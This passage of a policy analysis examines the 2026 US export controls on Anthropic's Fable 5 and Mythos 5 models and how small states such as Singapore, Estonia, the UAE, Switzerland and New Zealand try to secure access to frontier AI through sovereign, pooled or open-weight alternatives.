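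The order also covered foreigners inside the United States who were not permanent residents, so Anthropic could not have complied by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A Singaporean engineer on a work visa in California lost access, as did Anthropic's own foreign staff. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that queried Fable about once a minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m. (Saturday afternoon in New Zealand), less than five hours after the letter arrived.

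On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). An Estonian working for a listed American power company could therefore use Mythos, but the Estonian government could not. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable stayed under the licence requirement and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

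He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to an older model.

Mythos took longer to return abroad. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only for American organisations. Anthropic's foreign partners no longer faced a licence requirement, but their access still depended on the company's ongoing talks with the US government.

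### When using a model counts as an export

The United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips bound for China from October 2022, and in January 2025 it extended export controls to the weights (the trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. When a chip or a file of weights is exported, somebody abroad has the item itself, whereas a person who uses Fable receives only its answers.

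Under the June letter, that exchange counted as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One provision lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

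Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but had never used one against every foreign national.

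For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. The dispute is over whether a model that answers a user's question "releases" any technology to that user. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

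The government could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival developer could put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. It could also reply that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the first reply is weak because the deemed export rule exempts ordinary compiled software, even though a patient engineer can recover the source code from it. The second reply is stronger, but it supports blocking dangerous answers better than blocking all use.

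On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was legal. The legal doubts made no difference to foreign users in practice, because Anthropic complied the evening the order was issued. Foreign ministries also had no procedure of their own to follow, because Anthropic had to apply for the licence.

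### The three tiers of 2025

The Biden administration had tried a more orderly way to decide which countries could have American AI. Its Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, reserved preferential access for eighteen close allies and set a near-total ban for countries under an American arms embargo. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a middle tier of all other countries, whose imports of computing power would have been capped.

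Five of the eighteen favoured allies were small states: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. Singapore, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Iceland, Barbados and Rwanda were in the middle tier. The tiers did not follow NATO membership, since Iceland and the three Baltic states belong to the alliance and Ireland does not. They also split the EU, with much of eastern Europe in the middle tier, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

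The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Singapore's response was more cautious. MTI's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) records that members of parliament asked how the American chip rules would affect the semiconductor industry and the wider economy, and whether companies were using Singapore to get around the rules. The caps applied to whole countries, so they would probably have constrained Singapore, which hosts data centres for its region, well before they constrained Estonia.

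The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, before the main obligations took effect. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation. In June 2026 the administration issued an order with no tiers, which put New Zealand and Norway under the same licence requirement as China.

### What small states lost and how they responded

Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. But Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses that had already built the models into their work stopped mid-task, and *A/NZ’s Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call* (Wright, 2026) describes an immediate effect on corporate technology teams in New Zealand and Australia. Anthropic's other models kept running, however, and IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites this against talk of a "kill switch" for Europe. AI Frontiers adds that OpenAI's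 GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable, remained available. Most office work could therefore continue with little loss.

Cyber defence was harder to replace. Before the order, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June and lost it ten days later. Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June, so they probably started with the Preview. The order named only the two newer models, and it is unclear whether these bodies could go back to the Preview.

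New Zealand may have gained and lost access to Mythos in the same weekend. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* lists a headline about the country getting access, dated 13 June, the day after the order. It also argues that New Zealand's cyber defence agency works with tools that a foreign government can revoke in an afternoon. Most small states had less to lose because they had never been offered Mythos. Only fifteen countries had, fewer than a tenth of the UN's membership.

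In Singapore's parliament on 7 July, Kenneth Tiong MP asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions and, if it did not need the best models, how far behind the frontier it could acceptably be. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that frontier access was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research. The French president reacted much more strongly, warning that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

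Just before NATO's July summit, Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). She did not comment on the withdrawal itself, but a few days earlier, allies' access to Mythos had depended on permission from Washington.

In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, demanded triple the public investment in European models and an audit of how far public bodies depend on foreign AI. It warned that the United States could shut down systems in hospitals, banks and energy companies at any moment. AI Frontiers judged that European public services had not yet built American models deeply into their work, which makes this a warning about the future. More than 100 American and allied cyber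 experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Since 30 June, foreigners have needed no American licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rules for future models are less clear. An executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the export controls turned this voluntary review into required oversight.

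Other developers have already changed how they release models. On 26 June another American company gave its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said it did so at the government's request. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The description seems fair, except that a licensing regime normally has published criteria. Without them, a small state would not know how to qualify as a trusted partner.

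The rules on chips are more explicit. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally removes the diffusion framework, which the department never enforced. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Data centres anywhere need a licence if they use such chips to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

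| | January 2025 framework (never enforced) | June 2026 order | November 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, Norway, Finland | Top tier | Licence needed for both models | Not among the five countries named |
| Singapore | Middle tier | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for advanced chips |
| Estonia, Barbados, Rwanda | Middle tier | Licence needed for both models | Not among the five countries named |

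The summary of the November rule covers chips and rented computing power but mentions no restriction on using a model. The rule also avoids the legal problem of the June letter, because the agency controls remote use through conditions on the chips. Chips are plainly goods, so the agency does not have to argue that remote use is itself an export.

A Singaporean company can use an American model without a licence, but a supplier needs a licence to sell that company the advanced chips to run its own model. No licence is needed for sales to companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. The easiest way to expand computing power in Singapore is therefore to let an American company own it, which leaves the country more exposed to future American orders.

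### How secure foreign access is

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to a frontier model is a privilege that the producer state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. The June order closely fits that description, since it took effect within hours and the first exemptions went to American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect the practice to spread, because other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems.

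The opposing argument is that such bans harm the United States too much to last. AI Frontiers made this case a week into the ban and correctly predicted that access would return. It argued that barring American developers' foreign staff from using their companies' models would stop those companies from building new ones. It also argued that the developers need foreign revenue and data, and that the chip industry relies on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CEPA adds that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for more predictable suppliers, including Chinese ones.

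The way the ban ended supports only part of this argument. When Lutnick eased the controls, he cited progress with Anthropic and a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The published passages of his letters mention no ally or foreign customer. Commercial worries may still have mattered. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

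Even if foreign revenue does restrain Washington, it protects large markets much better than small ones. An American developer would be hurt by losing all its customers in the EU but would hardly notice losing those in Barbados. The June order did damage within the United States because it was so broad that American customers and Anthropic's own engineers also lost the models. An order naming a few small countries would do far less damage there, especially once developers can verify who their users are. The 18 days are therefore weak evidence of how long a narrower ban would last.

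The episode largely meets Farrell and Newman's two conditions for weaponised interdependence. The United States had jurisdiction over Anthropic, and the June letter gave it a way to issue the order. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but because Anthropic obeyed at once, it was as effective as an order with a secure basis. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. That data could be used for surveillance, although nothing in this episode suggests that the US government used it that way.

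The motive fits the theory of weaponised interdependence less well, because the theory is about putting pressure on other states, and Washington asked nothing of New Zealand or Estonia in exchange for restoring the models. AI Frontiers calls it plausible that the government wanted to stop Fable for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were available. If so, small states lost access as bystanders to a dispute between the US government and an American company, and they had no concession to offer that would have ended it.

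The theory also predicts that states that fear coercion will look for alternatives, and Woodward and Rogoyski see this in the scramble for other suppliers that followed. So far the evidence is mostly statements and plans, and it is too early to tell how many customers have left. Chinese models may not be a lasting alternative, because China could restrict future releases, as the United States did.

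An exit might develop as it did in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Small EU members such as Estonia could share in Galileo, but no small state built a global navigation system alone.

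## How states try to secure access to AI: the Emirati bargain, the Swiss public model and pooled projects

The June 2026 withdrawal gave dependent states a stronger reason to want AI that nobody could take away. Almost none of them can afford to build a frontier model alone. The United Arab Emirates has instead paid for a close relationship with the United States, and Switzerland has built a cheaper public model. A group of researchers wants mid-sized countries to share the cost of building a frontier model.

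### What a frontier model costs

A leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025, according to the Paris Peace Forum's blueprint for a multinational project. Costs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate a run would cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 ($480 million × 2.4³). The price of a leading computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to about $21 billion over the same period.

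These projections are rough because developers rarely publish their costs. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

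Barbados has a GDP of $7 billion to $8 billion, and training a single leading AI model in 2028 would cost most of that. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost most of Estonia's GDP. Norway could pay for either from its sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion, but it would still need researchers who have trained such models before, and most of them work for a few companies. It would also have to keep spending, because newer models overtake a frontier model within months.

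Training a model to match older AI capabilities quickly gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 22, before counting any improvement in chips. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions in 2026. A determined small state can build a model that would have been impressive a few years ago, which is enough for many public services.

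### What a small state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski list four kinds of control that a state with no frontier developer could have. The costs are their own order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Form of control | What the state pays for | Indicative cost | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | Its own machines, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign model becomes unavailable |
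| Data and governance | Control of training and operational data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| National models | Adapting open-weight models to national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people who can run and adapt the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge or use what it buys |

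Domestic inference is the only one of the four that keeps a service running when a foreign supplier stops. The hardware for one copy of a large model is fairly cheap. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, its open-weight model, which comes to about $2–3 million at the $30,000–50,000 per chip implied by the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster. To serve many users, a government would need several copies, as well as a building, reliable power, spare parts and engineers, bringing the total to tens of millions of dollars.

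Even this portfolio may be too expensive for the smallest states. An evaluation team costing $20 million a year would take up about 0.25% of Barbados's output. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that small states pool machines regionally, and warn against letting AI crowd out basic security. The attacks they reviewed mostly exploited unpatched systems and weak passwords, so they think spending on those problems almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training a model.

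The United Kingdom is paying for domestic inference, national models, evaluation and talent, but it could still lose access to American frontier models. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that for a state with these resources, the remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because no amount of domestic equipment guarantees access to an American frontier model.

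### The Emirati bargain

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of about eleven million people, has tried to reduce that diplomatic exposure through investment. In November 2025 its AI minister, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said the country had invested $148 billion in AI since the start of 2024, according to Semafor's *UAE touts $148B investment in AI* (2025). About $49 billion of this was invested overseas, and $27 billion was for Stargate, a data centre project near Abu Dhabi. Builders did not finish the first part of the site until a year after the minister spoke, so the total probably includes money committed but not yet spent.

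Stargate is part of a larger campus that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) puts the campus's planned capacity at five gigawatts, starting with one, and calls it the largest such project outside the United States. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt costs $30–50 billion, so the full campus would cost $150–250 billion. The Emirati company G42 leads the consortium with American partners.

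In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. This process began before the campus, with G42 phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024, G42 announced a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, along with an agreement in which the two companies gave assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents these commitments as a way to reassure American regulators about how the UAE uses American technology. The UAE also joined Pax Silica, a US-led economic security initiative, in January 2026, and it is investing in digital infrastructure in the United States.

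The UAE has received a lot in return for these concessions. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029 (Microsoft, 2025). American companies also get sites with capital and electricity ready, which they find hard to obtain at home. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a year sooner. A small state with spare electricity therefore has some bargaining power even without Emirati wealth, although it could offer much less than a five-gigawatt campus.

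The agreement mainly covers chips and data centres, and it did not exempt Emiratis from the June order, which applied to every foreign national. The UAE can host American machines on agreed terms and still need Washington's permission to use a particular model. The UAE Embassy calls the framework a "gold standard" for allies' access to American technology, but the June episode suggests that this access did not reliably include the best models.

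#### Data centres as targets

The campus also gave Iran something to threaten. After the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked Gulf states (The National, 2026). In early March, Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026). These were the first military strikes to directly hit a major technology company's data centres.

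Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* reports that capital costs for new Gulf data centres may rise by 15–20% as operators pay for stronger buildings, anti-drone systems and backup power. At a base cost of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, that would add $4.5–10 billion per gigawatt. Operators also need special insurance because ordinary commercial policies usually exclude acts of war.

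Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of one campus covering ten square miles. Work at the original site has continued. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned capacity, were complete. The buildings were only then entering the testing phase that precedes normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

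Soliman argues against moving AI work out of the Gulf. The Middle East Institute likewise expects the investment to continue, because sovereign wealth funds plan over generations and a few strikes will not deter them. That seems right about investors, but customers have different concerns. A hospital that runs its records through a Gulf data centre needs the centre to be working next week. Small states generally find it harder to provide that reliability because of their geography. The United States can put data centres thousands of kilometres apart on its own soil, while the UAE is spreading its sites across a territory about the size of Maine.

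### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland, with about nine million people, has spent much less and has not tried to build a frontier model. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus. They published the trained parameters, the training code and the method for assembling the data, so other researchers can inspect how they made the model or repeat the work. Most developers of open-weight models publish only the parameters.

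Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They excluded websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their pages, including older copies of those sites. They also used a training method that limits how much text the model memorises word for word.

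A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the larger model, that gives:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main run took about three months and more than six million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The run used up to 4,096 chips at a time on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips of the same type.

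The Swiss institutions have not published the full cost of their language model. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity, a magazine for Swiss people abroad, complained that it cost ten million francs. Compute for the main run would cost about $12 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, so the critic's figure is plausible for that run but too low for the whole project. EPFL's *Apertus* gives more than ten million GPU hours for the model and related research, and salaries and the Alps supercomputer are additional costs. Another country would also have to acquire or rent a similar machine to do the same.

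The project required specialised staff as well as chips. Engineers had to fix storage, driver and network problems that appeared only when thousands of chips ran together. At one point the centre sent so many requests to check websites' permissions that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Coles and colleagues include employees of Nvidia and the American manufacturer HPE, so the Swiss team could work with its suppliers' engineers, which might not be possible for a country that falls out with its suppliers.

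#### How good Apertus is and who uses it

Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and beat some open-weight models. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype*, reports that the larger Apertus model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that at launch it was about two years behind the best American models.

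The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. It can process images and sound, follows instructions better and uses software tools better. It is still weaker than other open-weight models at tasks with several independent steps. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, found its answers more useful than before, but too often unsupported by the documents it was supposed to draw on. Liip had not yet used it for clients.

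Apertus has done best where confidentiality and languages matter most. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, both the documents and the technology stay under the canton's control. A Basel news outlet runs the model on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026). EPFL researchers have also built medical models on it.

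Users had downloaded Apertus four million times by September 2026, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. One of those came from AI Singapore, which adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages as part of its SEA-LION project. It chose Apertus because researchers could see exactly what data had gone into it. A small state can therefore avoid much of the cost of starting from scratch by adapting another small state's public model, and the two governments do not have to negotiate because the licence is open to all.

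Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The project has had some success by that standard. It gives Swiss public bodies a translator that no foreign government can switch off, and Swiss engineers now know how to train a large model. However, Apertus would not have replaced Mythos for a Swiss cyber defence agency in June.

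### Pooling among "bridge powers"

The Paris Peace Forum's 2025 blueprint, written by 29 researchers and policy specialists, is more ambitious. It argues that "AI bridge powers", countries with strong research and some compute, could together build a model near the frontier. A bridge power acting alone can either adopt foreign systems and risk a cut-off, data theft or worsening terms, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

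The economic argument for pooling is that a model costs the same to train whether one million people use it or one billion, while the cost of inference grows with use. Countries can therefore share the training bill and each pay for their own inference. If the EU bought the $20.6 billion cluster projected for 2028 and members paid in proportion to their economies, Estonia, with about 0.2% of the EU's output, would pay around $41 million, roughly the price of a modest domestic inference centre. It would have to pay again for later clusters, and would presumably get a correspondingly small say in how the project was run.

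The blueprint proposes a few large facilities, so that enough researchers work together, with some computing spread among the members. Countries could contribute money, machines, data or staff. It cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model for sharing costs, and proposes that appointed managers take most decisions so that the project does not have to wait for every government to agree. It leaves open whether all members would have equal rights to the finished model or rights that depend on what they contributed. This may be the most important clause in the agreement for small states, because unequal rights could leave them dependent on other members, and the partnership is meant to end such dependence.

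#### Whether the pool would be large enough

The blueprint's main evidence on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available pool. A French researcher who has spent fifteen years at an American company counts among the 87, and the project would have to persuade that person to leave. According to the blueprint, good salaries and a public mission should attract such people, and they may attract some.

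Compute is the harder problem. By the blueprint's figures, the six other members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, about 7% of the 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint relies on five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, or around half a million in total. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 and a stated plan to reach one million.

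Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who work on AI governance in Sweden, updated the argument in 2026. New techniques let data centres in different countries train one model together, so Europe may not have to put all its chips and electricity in one place. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon power. They concede that the newer techniques are untested on the largest models and that pooling adds no chips. Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI compute, and they expect a large gap to last through 2030.

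The blueprint argues that a partnership could try better methods instead of matching American spending, as the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral did when they came fairly close to the frontier for less money. That is possible, but American developers can copy a good method once it is published and apply it with more compute. A model somewhat behind the frontier, with guaranteed access for members, is a more realistic goal than parity, and it would still be much better than what most members could build alone.

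Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make an argument for partnership that does not depend on reaching the frontier first. Members of a partnership could insist on more caution in how models are trained and tested, while a country that only buys access has no influence over either. They admit that shared ownership would not guarantee caution, because governments that had spent billions to catch up might be as reluctant as any company to delay a release.

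International projects also tend to start slowly, and according to the blueprint, the window for affordable entry is closing. The ITER fusion reactor, one of the blueprint's precedents, is many years late. If a partnership took five years to negotiate, its planned first model could be obsolete before training began. Starting with a small group of willing countries, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest, would reduce that risk, but the group would have fewer chips.

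### Open-weight models as a fallback

A state that needs a backup now can download an open-weight model, which is more useful the closer it comes to the closed models the state might lose. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in cyber tests in July 2026, but ahead of the previous best open-weight model. These results are preliminary and come from two tests: writing code to exploit known flaws in browser software, and attacking a simulated network without active defenders. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the model's weights under its own licence, so other organisations can now run it themselves.

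Researchers often measure the gap by how long ago the best closed model was about as good as today's best open one.

| Tester and date | What it tested | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about pictures | About 7 months |
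| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figures come from its *Open-weight models*, and the British figure comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed by AISI's tests. Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so the gap may not have grown again. All the estimates are well under a year.

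For routine office work, such a delay hardly matters, and the fallback might be cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got about as far. The delay matters more in cyber defence, because an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

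Attackers can also use the open-weight models that a state keeps in reserve, and can remove their safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could work out how to exploit browser flaws from published fixes that users had not yet received. These models therefore pose a greater threat to a state that installs updates slowly. The state would face that threat even if it did not use open-weight models itself, so the threat is a reason to patch faster rather than to give up the reserve.

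#### Whether the fallback will last

Future open-weight models may not be available on the same terms. The Paris Peace Forum predicted in 2025 that security agencies would press developers to stop releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. It also noted that some licences restrict use, such as Meta's Llama licence, which prohibits most military applications. A defence ministry could therefore have a working copy of a model but lack permission to use it.

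In July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the lobbying that followed. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and member companies asked the government to regulate the use of such models rather than their publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite about Chinese models.

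American restrictions could affect a small state even if it had no restrictions of its own, because the hosting company or download site might be American. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the model weights on their own machines and have enough chips to run them. They also recommend having at least two outside suppliers, preferably one in each producer country, and regularly testing the switch to the reserve model. A country with close American security ties may find it politically impossible to use a Chinese supplier, in which case the stored copy matters more.

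### Does a data centre full of American chips help?

The main objection to all these projects is that they move the dependence without ending it. The Emirati campus, the Swiss supercomputer and the planned European gigafactories all need American-designed chips. The Paris Peace Forum acknowledges in a footnote that its plan assumes continued access to such hardware. CNAS found the same pattern across its index of sovereign AI projects, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that national data centres mostly shift exposure from one part of the American industry to another.

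The shift does not bring independence, as the objection says, but it can still be worth paying for. In June, the US government stopped a hosted model within hours. A ban on chip sales to Switzerland would take effect more slowly, because the processors already in the Alps supercomputer would keep working. Ticino could keep translating with them until they wore out or became obsolete, which might take several years. Switzerland could use that time to find another supplier or settle the dispute.

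| Arrangement | If Washington blocks a model | If Washington blocks new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model, run by its developer | Service stops within hours | Little immediate effect |
| American-run data centre on national soil | Operator must obey, so the model stops | Expansion stops |
| Open-weight or public model on the state's own machines | Service continues | Service continues until the machines need replacing |
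| Shared frontier model on members' machines | Service continues | Current model continues, but later ones fall behind |

Who runs the computers therefore matters more than where they are. An American company must obey American government orders even in Abu Dhabi, whereas a public agency in Lugano need not. A company's ownership can also change. Public AI, a group that promotes publicly funded AI, cites Silo, a Finnish company that benefited from public supercomputers. When the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo, it acquired expertise that Finland had paid to develop.

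Exported chips could become a stronger means of control. The November 2026 rule already attaches conditions to the remote use of some of them, and members of Congress have proposed that advanced chips should be able to report their location. If manufacturers could also disable chips remotely, a state's own data centre would be almost as easy to switch off as a hosted model. For now, a government that owns its chips and stores its model weights has meaningful protection against being cut off.

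That margin covers ordinary services better than frontier cyber defence, where a state still needs the producer's consent. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for it in advance, through agreements like those that protect energy supplies. Such an agreement would publish the grounds for any restriction, require consultation beforehand, and exempt or compensate allies. The UAE could offer Washington capital and electricity, and the Netherlands has ASML, whose machines the leading chipmakers need. Most small states have no comparable asset, so they would have to bargain as a group or rely on an existing alliance.

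## New Zealand: a distant state inside an intelligence alliance

New Zealand has about five million people, and its nearest large neighbour, Australia, is some 2,000 kilometres away. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. New Zealanders used to feel that isolation gave them some protection from global threats. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon wrote that this was "no longer the case" in his foreword to *New Zealand’s Cyber Security Strategy 2026–2030* (2026), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC).

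### Why distance no longer protects

Attackers abroad had reached New Zealand well before frontier AI. In 2021 hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into two parliamentary networks. The same year, criminals locked the Waikato health board's computer systems, which cut off its phones and forced it to cancel surgeries. In December 2025 intruders stole the records of around 100,000 patients from Manage My Health, an online health service. Foreign companies can also cause harm by accident, as when a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike shut down supermarket checkouts and disrupted Christchurch Airport in July 2024.

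New Zealand's location makes it a target in some ways. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* (2026), the annual assessment by the domestic intelligence service (NZSIS), describes the country as ideal for tracking satellites because it has little radio interference and few other ground stations cover the region. In the past year, NZSIS and other agencies stopped a Chinese observatory with close government links from installing tracking equipment there. The observatory had worked through a local company that probably did not know the equipment could collect data of military value.

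Membership of the Five Eyes makes New Zealand a more attractive target for foreign spies. According to NZSIS, they want information that gives them an advantage over New Zealand or its partners. The agency has detected several states spying on the country, but only China doing so at scale.

### What the security agencies expect from AI

The intelligence service treats generative AI mainly as a tool of persuasion. It says hostile states and violent extremists use AI to cheaply produce messages that exploit particular people's grievances. Islamic State supporters use it to translate propaganda, and white-identity extremists have used it to modernise recordings of Hitler. New Zealanders have seen this material, and the service believes it contributed to radicalising some of them. However, none of the service's six key assessments mentions AI, and it refers readers to a different agency for advice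 on cyber threats. When it released the assessment, NZSIS (2026) also acknowledged that it has intelligence gaps and that other explanations are possible.

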